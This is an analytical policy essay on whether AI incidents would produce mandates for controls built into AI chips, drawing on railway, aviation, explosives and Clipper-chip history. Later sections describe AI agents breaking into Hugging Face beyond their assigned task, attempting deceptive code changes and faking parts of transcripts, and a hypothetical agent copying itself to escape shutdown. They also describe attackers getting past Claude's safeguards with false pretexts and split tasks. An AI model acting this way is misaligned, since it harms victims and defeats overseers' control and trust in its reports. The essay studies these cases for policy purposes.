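Most research on this starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon built on an earlier theory that problems, solutions, people and occasions for making decisions move through an organisation separately and meet unpredictably, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). He sorted policymaking into three streams. In one, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster. In another, specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone asks for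 them. The third, politics, covers elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests. Kingdon called the chance to join all three a policy window, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain.

A disaster draws attention to a problem and creates some of the political support for acting on it, but it doesn't produce a workable proposal. Kingdon was mainly explaining how issues get onto the agenda, and many proposals that get there are never adopted.

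Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied which disasters get that far. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using congressional hearings and news coverage to track attention after each event. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book list five things Birkland expected to matter: media coverage, the deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to speak about it, and the tone of what they say about existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, perhaps because witnesses at the two kinds of hearing discussed different things. When an earthquake hearing did not concern a particular quake, witnesses mostly discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief, whether or not a storm had just hit.

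Seismologists and engineers had a programme to argue for between disasters. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so a storm that killed many people mainly led to clean-up funding. The size of an AI incident is therefore a poor basis for predicting policy, because the death toll is only one part of one of the five factors.

Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, covers aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. The Simons Center (2012) describes it as a critical look at the assumption that governments learn from catastrophes. The book distinguishes changes in how people understand a problem, changes in laws, and changes in political alliances, and an event can produce one without the others. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, concludes that their effects vary over time and between fields.

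AI looks more like earthquakes than hurricanes, since it has a community of specialists with proposals ready. Their presence makes some legal change more likely, but chip rules are not necessarily the most likely change, because many of the proposals concern models and developers.

### Automatic brakes for trains

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, pointed to the lack of positive train control, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railroad Safety and Positive Train Control Extension Act (S. 650)*. Positive train control tracks a train's speed and its permission to occupy the line, and stops the train if the crew breaks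 either limit. On 16 October, 34 days after the crash, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control.

That speed is misleading because the proposal was 38 years old and the bill was nearly finished when the Chatsworth crash happened. The NTSB had asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of a rail safety bill before the crash, and *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (Peterman 2008) lists a deadline for train control among the bill's main provisions. The crash probably hurried the final agreement.

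The law also passed despite poor economics. *Railroads derailment positive train control deadline Congress* (2015), a news article from the month Congress relaxed the deadline, gives industry cost estimates of $10 billion to $14 billion and a federal estimate that the costs outweighed the benefits by 20 to 1. Twenty-five deaths led Congress to pass the law in 2008 despite the cost, but the railroads still fell behind schedule.

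Congress had required railroads to install positive train control by 31 December 2015. In August of that year the railroad regulator reported that most companies would miss the deadline, and rail lobbyists asked for more time. In October Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, or the end of 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. It did so even though, five months earlier, an Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia after taking a curve at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Train control would have prevented that crash too.

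The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, more than twelve years after Chatsworth, that the system was running on all 57,536 miles the law covered. Taxpayers had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Meanwhile, 20 accidents that train control could have prevented had killed 24 people and injured 358 by early 2019, according to an NTSB count in Route Fifty's *‘At-Risk’ Railroads Hit Safety Equipment Deadline, Officials Say* (2019).

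Some of the delay came from the requirement that every railroad's equipment work with everyone else's, since locomotives often run on track that another company owns. The deadline also narrowed the choice of design. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) describes a more ambitious system that would have added capacity and saved fuel. No American railroad was installing it because of its cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadlines.

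### Collision warnings for aircraft

On 31 August 1986 a small private Piper hit an Aeroméxico DC-9 over Cerritos, California. Fox 5 DC's *A look back at a 1986 fatal plane crash* reports that the crash killed 64 people on the jet, three in the Piper and 15 on the ground. Nineteen days later Donald Engen, who ran the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said the agency would make airlines install collision-avoidance equipment, after years of leaving the matter to industry. "We're going to force the issue," Engen told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* (1986).

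The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and closing speed, then divides the distance by the speed to get the time left. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. When the time left falls to between 20 and 30 seconds, depending on altitude, TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres.

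As with train control, most of the work came before the crash at Cerritos. According to the FAA's history of TCAS, airlines began looking for a collision-avoidance system after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and a 1978 collision over San Diego pushed the FAA to hurry. The agency chose the basic design in 1981 and had spent more than $50 million on research by the time of Cerritos. Piedmont Airlines had also flown a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled services by then. The mandate still took three catastrophic collisions over 30 years. Congress had responded to the first mainly by creating the FAA.

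In August 1987 the FAA proposed a rule requiring TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, on passenger aircraft. On 30 December Congress passed a broadly similar requirement covering every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats (Office of Technology Assessment, *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, 1989). The statute's main addition was a fixed deadline, the end of 1991. About half of the 70 comments on the FAA's proposal raised concerns about the schedule, but the agency could no longer change it.

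TCAS alone might not have prevented the Cerritos crash, because the Piper's transponder did not report its altitude. TCAS could have warned the jet's crew that an aircraft was near, but it could not have told them whether to climb or descend. Congress kept the TCAS requirement and addressed this gap by also ordering the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders on more aircraft.

TCAS equipment would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per aircraft, or up to $300 million for the whole fleet. Airlines mostly accepted the mandate in principle but disputed the timetable. *Implementing TCAS*, the second part of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, estimated that each installation would take 500 to 1,000 hours of labour and that the industry needed about 1,000 more technicians. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 1993. FAA's *TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) justified the extension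 partly by the risk that airlines would take mechanics away from other safety work.

By the new deadline, every airliner with more than 30 seats flying in or into the United States, except Concorde, had the collision-avoidance system TCAS, according to Lopez. Congress did not require cargo aircraft to carry such equipment until 2000, when it passed another law with a deadline at the end of 2002, as FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* explains. Mid-air collision risk has since fallen by 90 per cent, partly because of TCAS, according to an FAA presentation cited by The Air Current.

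An earlier warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into the ground, went through the same stages faster. The FAA ordered it in December 1974, after a series of crashes and pressure from Congress, and gave airlines a year to install it. False alarms made pilots distrust it. The FAA allowed six more months, but some airlines didn't finish until the end of 1976. Crashes of this kind then fell sharply.

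In the latest case, still unresolved, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB has recommended receivers that show pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Private pilots often use portable versions already, and the victims' families lobbied hard. Even so, the House and Senate passed competing bills, and in July 2026 the NTSB was still pressing them to reconcile the two (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November but not the military ones (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

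They announced a full agreement on 7 December, more than 22 months after the collision, and hoped to attach it to a year-end spending bill. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) gives a deadline of the end of 2031.

Another compulsory device had already failed in that collision. Aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their positions, but the helicopter crew had the broadcast off for security reasons, although they were on a training flight. Investigators found that the equipment wasn't working anyway, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the new bill would stop routine and proficiency flights from using the exemption for sensitive government missions. A chip mandate would face the same pressure for exemptions, because intelligence agencies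 and the military would be among the first buyers to ask for chips that don't report their location.

### Marked explosives and unmarked gunpowder

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a plastic explosive, in a radio-cassette player. Plastic explosives give off very little vapour, so dogs and detection machines can miss them. Chemists knew how to make them easier to detect by mixing in a small amount of a compound that evaporates more readily.

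Governments signed a treaty requiring a detectable marker in plastic explosives in Montreal on 1 March 1991, a little over two years after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The United States made marking a legal requirement in April 1996, and the treaty took effect in June 1998, once 35 countries had ratified it. Military and police forces then had 15 years to use up, destroy or mark their old stocks, so the last American deadline fell in 2013. Marking would not have saved Flight 103 unless someone at the airport had also used equipment that could detect the marker. But few companies made plastic explosives, the additive was cheap, and hardly anyone had a reason to defend explosives that were hard to detect.

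The same American statute imposed no such requirement on gunpowder. On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Some legislators wanted manufacturers to add taggants, tiny coded particles that survive an explosion and let investigators identify who made the material and when. Manufacturers had tested taggants in the 1970s, and Switzerland already required them in commercial explosives.

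The 1996 law ordered the Treasury to study tagging explosives but excluded black and smokeless powder, which gun owners use, from the study. The National Rifle Association and the powder makers had argued that the tagging particles, or taggants, might make powder unsafe or less accurate, and many gun owners feared a step towards tracing their ammunition. That July, a pipe bomb filled with smokeless powder exploded at the Atlanta Olympics. President Clinton pressed again for taggants in gunpowder, but Congress agreed only to a separate study. In 1998 a National Research Council committee advised against requiring identification taggants in powder at that time.

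Powder taggants would not have affected the Oklahoma City bombing, because McVeigh's bomb was mostly fertiliser and racing fuel, and taggants help catch a bomber afterwards rather than prevent the explosion. The comparison is still useful because the same Congress, responding to the same attack, required one additive and refused even to study the other. The main differences were whom the additive would affect and how well those people were organised.

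### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip is the closest historical parallel to a general chip mandate, because it put a government function inside hardware that ordinary people would use. The White House announced it on 16 April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls, and two federal agencies would each hold half of each chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls.

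The Clipper standard was formally voluntary. The government hoped its own purchases would make Clipper the normal choice, and AT&T sold a phone device that contained the chip. Technology companies, civil liberties groups and cryptographers objected. Foreign customers were unlikely to buy a phone whose calls the American government could decrypt, so a manufacturer that adopted Clipper risked losing export sales.

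In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the chip's police access. Before each call, the sending chip transmitted a block of data that police would need to recover the key. The receiving chip checked the block against a 16-bit checksum, a short number that should match the rest of the data, and refused the call if it didn't. But a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed the check. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would contain nothing police could use.

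By 1996 Clipper had failed. The administration then turned to export controls, letting companies sell stronger encryption abroad if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It abandoned that too, and largely freed encryption exports in 2000.

Three attacks during these years gave supporters of government access to encryption an opportunity to press for it. The first World Trade Center bombing came seven weeks before the Clipper announcement, and the Oklahoma City bombing came two years after it. The third, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. Two days later, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted products, but he dropped the idea within about five weeks. The Patriot Act, passed that October in response to the attacks, greatly expanded the government's power to monitor communications but did not require products to include such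 access.

### Four questions about each device

Four questions help explain these outcomes. Did the device already exist? Would it plainly have prevented the harm? Who paid? Was the opposition organised?

| Case | Did the device exist? | Would it have prevented the harm? | Who paid? | Organised opposition? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control, Chatsworth | Yes, but not as a network across railroads | Yes | Railroads, with federal help | Yes, over cost and timing | Law in 34 days, complete after 12 years |
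| Collision avoidance, Cerritos | Yes, as tested prototypes | Probably, if the Piper had reported its altitude | Airlines | Yes, over timing | Law in 16 months, complete after 7 years |
| Marked plastic explosives, Pan Am 103 | Yes | Only with suitable detectors | A few manufacturers | Little | Treaty in 26 months, old stocks gone after 24 years |
| Gunpowder taggants, Oklahoma City | Yes, with disputes over safety | No | Powder makers and gun owners | Yes, over principle | No mandate |
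| Clipper chip | Yes, with a serious flaw | No disaster turned on it | Phone buyers and exporters | Yes, over principle | Abandoned |

The outcomes in these cases seem to have depended more on what opponents objected to than on whether the hardware worked or the opposition was organised. Working hardware was necessary, but every device existed in some form. Railroads and airlines had powerful lobbies and still lost. They complained that the equipment was expensive and the deadline too short, and Congress could satisfy them with more time and, for the railroads, public money. Gun owners and encryption users objected to the device itself, so changing the price or schedule could not satisfy them.

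It also helps when people can easily see that the device would have prevented the disaster. After Chatsworth, almost anyone could understand that automatic brakes would have stopped the train, but nobody could say anything similar about Clipper. I put some weight on both patterns, but five cases chosen for their interest can't establish either.

### The same questions about AI chips

For an export mandate, the answers are fairly encouraging. Location checks could run as firmware on recent chips, and by Avellar and Grunewald's estimates the whole system would cost well under the $300 million that TCAS was expected to cost airlines, even over several years. Chipmakers would object, but partly over engineering, delays and reliability, which Congress knows how to bargain about. The weak point is prevention, because a location check could have helped prevent the hospital attack only if the attackers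 used smuggled chips, and even then it might not have exposed the smuggling in time.

A general mandate looks much more like Clipper. Renewable licences and workload checks need more development before anyone could require them on every advanced chip. A mandate would reduce foreign sales and create a risk that a fault or a hostile official could shut down a customer's computers. Many opponents would object to the government having that power at all, so a longer deadline would not satisfy them.

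The answer on prevention could change if an AI agent copied itself to servers at a dozen cloud companies and kept running for three weeks because nobody could find every copy. Investigators could then write that chips needing a new licence each day would have stopped most of the copies within a day, if officials could tell which licences to withhold. That finding would be comparable to the one about the missing automatic brakes at Chatsworth. An attack on a hospital by a criminal gang would be unlikely to produce such a clear finding.

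Someone would also have to write the mandate. The NTSB asked for train control for decades before it became compulsory, and its recommendations are the basis of the 2026 aviation bill. AI has no investigator with comparable independence, legal powers and public standing. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators had access only to the period and records that OpenAI gave them. Without a body like the NTSB, each side can offer its own account of what would have prevented an incident. The problem is worse when the culprit is unclear, as it was for years after the 2001 anthrax letters.

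### Where the comparison breaks down

Automatic train brakes act on whether the train has exceeded its speed limit, and TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, acts on the time to closest approach, which it calculates from distance and speed. An AI chip can't measure anything about its own work that shows harm so clearly. This undermines the comparison with these devices much more for a general chip mandate than for an export mandate, where the violation is the chip being in the wrong country.

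Governments can also enforce rules on foreign aircraft more easily than on exported chips. The United States could require TCAS on foreign airliners landing there because they had to enter American airspace. An exported chip may never come back. The exporting government can set conditions before the sale, but afterwards it depends on the buyer, the manufacturer's software or a foreign inspector. Overly strict conditions might also lead buyers to choose another country's chips, which is roughly what exporters feared from Clipper.

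A company's distance from the harm also matters. A railroad's own passengers die when its trains lack the required brakes, so the railroad gains something from installing them, and investigators naturally examine its equipment. Nvidia is several steps from the hospital, with a cloud provider, a model developer and a criminal in between. The manufacturers of plastic explosives were just as far from Flight 103, but governments regulated them anyway because there were few of them and marking was cheap. There are also few makers of advanced AI chips, which again favours the export mandate.

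Railroads and airlines had to refit equipment that would stay in service for decades, whereas data centres replace their AI chips after several years. A requirement on new chips would therefore cover most of the world's computing faster than a requirement on new locomotives would have covered the railways. It would not cover chips already in use when the incident happened, and if compromise deadlines were as long as those railroads and airlines won, more than one generation of chips could be sold before the requirement took effect.

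### The disasters nobody remembers

Safety experts remember Chatsworth and Cerritos because a mandate followed, so using such cases to show that disasters produce mandates is circular. The aviation record is weaker when counted by collision rather than by device. The collisions at the Grand Canyon in 1956, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986 were all catastrophes, but only Cerritos led to a TCAS law within two years. Train control had a similar run of crashes between 1970 and 2008 that produced no mandate. Including gunpowder taggants and Clipper corrects the bias a little, but those cases are also famous, and disasters after which a sensible device made no progress leave much less of a record.

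Disasters can also get too much credit for mandates, since Congress has required built-in controls without one. In October 1994 it required telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, and authorised $500 million to help pay for it. In 1996 it required new televisions to contain the V-chip, which lets parents block violent programmes. Both mandates covered communications hardware, so they are a closer comparison for AI chips than train brakes are. They also suggest that Congress will sometimes accept a built-in control when industry gets money or the device's owner decides whether to use it.

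A fair count of how often disasters lead to compulsory safety devices would start with a list of disasters chosen by a fixed rule, such as every American transport accident, bombing or industrial accident since 1950 that killed at least 20 people. For each one, researchers would record which compulsory devices people had already proposed, before looking at what happened next. They would then check separately whether a law followed within, say, five years and whether companies complied. Train control, for example, would count as a success in 2008 if judged by the law, but only in 2020 if judged by working equipment.

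Researchers would also need to know how often proposed devices become compulsory without a recent disaster. Suppose 25 per cent became compulsory within five years of a relevant disaster, and 15 per cent did in any other five-year period. The disaster would then have added ten percentage points, though people would quote the 25 per cent figure. Researchers would have to allow for campaigners proposing more devices after a disaster, including weak ones, which would lower the share that became compulsory.

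Very few cases resemble a general chip mandate. Clipper, the wiretapping law and the V-chip are perhaps the nearest, and their outcomes differed. A forecaster could reasonably use the transport cases to estimate how long an export mandate would take to pass and how far its deadline would slip, but there is hardly any base rate for a general mandate.

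## How blame would be assigned, and how that steers the response

After the Chatsworth crash, investigators had the wreckage and the signal records, and they could soon say what equipment would have stopped the train. An AI incident leaves less evidence. To show that a rule on chips would have helped, investigators would first need to establish what caused the harm, whether AI played a part, which model was involved, who ran it, and on what hardware. How much they can find out depends mostly on whether the attacker used a hosted model or ran one on private machines.

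| To establish | Evidence if a company hosted the model | Evidence if the attacker ran it privately |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | The victim's own records | The victim's own records |
| AI's part | Prompts, answers and timings in the host's logs | The speed and volume of the attack |
| Model | The host knows | A guess, unless police seize the machine |
| Operator | Account, payment and network details, possibly false | Ordinary police and intelligence work |
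| Hardware | The host or its cloud provider can look it up | Seized machines, or the records of whoever rented them out |

A victim can work out part of what happened on its own, but may not be able to identify the model responsible. After the July break-in, Hugging Face staff went through more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model, because the safeguards on hosted models blocked them from submitting real attack commands. They reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials. When the company disclosed the attack, it still didn't know which model had carried it out, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

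If the model ran on a private machine, that machine is the best evidence of who ran it and on which chips, so police who never find it may learn neither. If a company hosted the model, investigators could trace the chips but would have little reason to. For example, if the host's logs identified the hospital attackers' model and account within a week, the processors' serial numbers would add nothing to the criminal case.

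### A Chinese espionage campaign on an American model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much a host can establish about the misuse of its model. In mid-September 2025 the company found that a group was using its model, Claude, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful. Its operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

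Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. It also concluded that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, later told Congress why. He said the group had hidden its traffic behind a sophisticated network, its targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and its operators kept Chinese working hours, with lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are easy to imitate, so the attribution has to depend mostly on the network evidence, which Anthropic described only in general terms. Its account of what Claude did is much better supported because the company had its own records, though outsiders could not check them.

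The House Committee on Homeland Security treated Anthropic as a witness, and its letter asking the company to testify credited it with a "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). At a hearing of two subcommittees on 17 December, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican in the chair, thanked Anthropic for its report (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why the company had needed about two weeks to notice the attack and what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards. Google's witness answered by describing Google's own security framework and an industry coalition.

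Graham asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, more help for defenders, and for advanced chips to be kept from China. Graham said the operators had misused "an American model running on American infrastructure" because export controls had kept China from training models as good, and that their use of an American model was why Anthropic could catch them. This is plausible, although Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers.

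Chips came up in the debate over the espionage case, even though the campaign had not depended on any chip being in the wrong place. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and Magaziner wanted the government to hold them back until it could verify that nobody would use them to attack the United States. But these chips would have been in China legally, so a location check would have found nothing wrong. Verifying their use would require workload attestation, which has trouble telling an attack from a security test. The case gave members of Congress a reason to argue about whether to sell chips to China, but it did much less to support building verification features into them.

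### An agent whose developer came forward

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the July break-in as a customer. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

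California's lawsuit gives a different version, in which OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. In either version, the two companies identified the culprit within about a day of sharing information. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without any help, but a criminal would have rented the server under a false name and would not have responded to Hugging Face.

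OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They concluded that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

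The transcripts also helped show whether the agents were following orders, which matters a great deal for blame. Their instructions were to use one specified software flaw against each test target. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Without the transcripts, it would have been very hard to tell whether the company had lost control of its agents or ordered a break-in.

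METR's evidence is weaker on whether OpenAI was at fault. Besides limiting the dates, OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, though METR said OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's review did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report.

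The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found no case of the model lying but could not rule it out. One analysis agent's summary did not make clear that another agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

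The company's cooperation made it quick to establish that it and its model were responsible, but also let it limit the inquiry into its own conduct. The bills and lawsuits that followed concerned that conduct, not chips.

### The anthrax letters

There is no comparable record of an AI-assisted biological attack, so the best guide is an older attack that did not involve AI. In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The letters were dated 11 September 2001 and included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in the early years whether the attacker was a foreign state, a terrorist organisation, a domestic group or one person. Some politicians and commentators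 suspected Iraq.

Congress restricted access to dangerous pathogens before investigators had identified who sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The Patriot Act, signed that October, barred several categories of people, including many foreign nationals from countries the US listed as sponsors of terrorism, from possessing the most dangerous pathogens. A law signed in June 2002 required laboratories holding these pathogens to register with the government and people with access to them to undergo security checks.

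That August the public learned that investigators were looking at Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, but they later cleared him. In 2007 investigators used new genetic tests to trace the spores to a single batch at the same institute. Bruce Ivins, the researcher in charge of that batch, died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the origin of the spores could not be determined from the scientific evidence alone. By then investigators had spent more than 600,000 hours on the case.

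The laboratory rules preceded the genetic result by about five years. They fitted the eventual culprit poorly, since Ivins was an American Army scientist who already worked with anthrax legally, but they were a reasonable response to what officials knew in 2001. Legislators could tighten control of laboratories without agreeing on a suspect, because whoever posted the letters had to get the spores from somewhere.

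After an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, legislators could agree to tighten rules for laboratories, as they did after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and also for DNA suppliers, before anyone knew whether the attacker had used an AI model. Police might find the conversations on a suspect's laptop. But if finding the suspect took about seven years, as it did in the anthrax case, the model would be long obsolete and many of the chips that ran it would have been scrapped.

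### Why the account usually stops short of the chips

In all these cases officials acted on the first account most of them believed, before investigators had finished. Commerce did the same in June with its order against Fable 5, which it lifted after 18 days. Statutes last longer, and the laboratory rules stayed in force after the main suspect turned out to be an insider.

The first account of an incident has to identify a culprit and a harm, and usually how one led to the other, but it rarely has to mention the hardware. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent, but did not name a developer to blame. OpenAI supplied that information a day later, which gave legislators a usable answer about who was responsible.

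Attackers can also influence who is blamed first. Whoever sent the anthrax letters wrote them to look like the work of Islamist terrorists. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate real damage from decoy activity, and METR found that AI agents had faked small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An attacker who wanted the United States to blame China could use a Chinese open-weight model and work during Beijing office hours.

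Blame has a limited effect on the response because legislators often have a bill before they have an explanation of the incident, as Lieu did with the kill switch bill. The explanation therefore mostly affects which existing proposals, such as the Chip Security Act, look relevant. A believable report of smuggled chips might be enough to advance the act, even if the chips had made little difference to the attack.

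The most persuasive evidence for an export mandate would come from a seized server. If police found a server in a Chinese hacking group's office, and the serial numbers on its processors matched chips that Nvidia had sold to a buyer in Malaysia, anyone could understand the purpose of a location check. The evidence would be even stronger if the buyer had recently assured the Commerce Department that the chips were in Malaysia. Proof that a hostile laboratory had trained the attackers' model on diverted chips would matter more, since training takes thousands of chips, but it would probably depend on secret intelligence or a defector.

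Without a register to check against, investigators could not prove that the attacker used unregistered hardware. They could at most report that they failed to establish who owned the machines. That failure might become an argument for a register, as the anthrax letters became an argument for registering laboratories.

The best evidence for a general mandate would be a data centre's log showing that a developer had lied about shutting down a dangerous system.

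Investigators should also ask whether the attack depended on the hardware used. Attackers who ran a trained model on eight smuggled processors could probably have rented eight others, in which case the smuggling was still a crime but didn't make the attack possible. Politicians will probably act before investigators answer this question.

### When AI's part is in dispute

Even with good records, people may disagree about how much an AI system contributed. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the benefit someone gets from a model compared with attempting the same thing without it. Suppose police find that a person who poisoned a town's water had spent months asking a chatbot about toxins. A prosecutor would call this assistance, and the developer would reply that a search engine or a textbook would have given the same answers. Nobody can rerun the crime without the chatbot, so researchers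 could only approximate that comparison by giving people of similar skill the same tasks with and without a model.

The espionage campaign shows that full logs don't settle the disagreement. A sceptic could point out that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, that Claude used no fundamentally new techniques, and that it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. But Graham estimated that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. Both can be true because Claude supplied labour, whereas a search engine supplies only information. Comparing Claude to a search engine is therefore mostly unhelpful for cyberattacks, but it is fairer in biology, at least when the question is what an attacker could have learned elsewhere.

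A dispute over AI's role in an incident makes an inquiry much easier to agree on than a chip mandate. A legislator who doubts that AI mattered can still vote to find out, and a developer can support an inquiry without admitting anything. To support a mandate, people have to accept both that AI mattered and that the hardware did. If 70 per cent of legislators accepted the first claim and half of those accepted the second, only 35 per cent would accept both.

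There was little doubt about AI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, but people still asked for an investigation. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, calls on the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Investigating before regulating is sensible, but a slow inquiry could outlast Congress's willingness to pass anything.

### Proposals for a standing investigator

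*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the most complete American proposal, borrowing from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous pathogens. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. It might claim that the model can't help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and its documentation to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to make the resulting improvements.

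Ortega's trigger avoids a weakness of the state laws, which mostly depend on deaths or large losses. But the proposal covers only models that developers have released to the public, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that the same method could in principle extend to internal use. A downloaded model running on private machines is a harder problem, because the 24 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer might never discover it.

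According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training produced the behaviour. It would prefer that independent researchers do this work or at least review it. A commenter on the forum version of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought that this still left too much to the companies. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, and a law requiring companies to accept them after incidents above a set severity.

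Legal access would have made the biggest difference in July. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have examined the months before the attack without worrying about whether the next company would invite it in. It could also publish early findings, as the NTSB usually does about a month after an accident, giving legislators something more reliable than the first press reports. For the hospital attack, a month might be enough to establish whether a gang or an AI agent was responsible.

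None of this would automatically lead investigators to examine the chips. Ortega's agency could require changes from AI developers, and METR's questions concern how models behave. An investigator could add hardware to its standard questions and record, for every serious incident, where the chips were, who owned them and whether an export licence covered them. After twenty incidents, Congress would know how often diverted chips had played a part.

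## How open-weight, domestic and foreign systems change the answer

The same gang could have carried out the hospital attack, with the same nine days without patient records, using an American closed model, a foreign closed model, an American open-weight model, or a Chinese open-weight model running on chips that someone had either bought lawfully or smuggled. Patients would suffer the same harm in all five cases, but different rules might have prevented it, and Washington can impose only some of them.

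### Closed models

Model-level rules fit American closed models well, because the developer could have stopped the gang by detecting it and closing its accounts. The order against Fable 5 showed that the government can make a developer act within hours.

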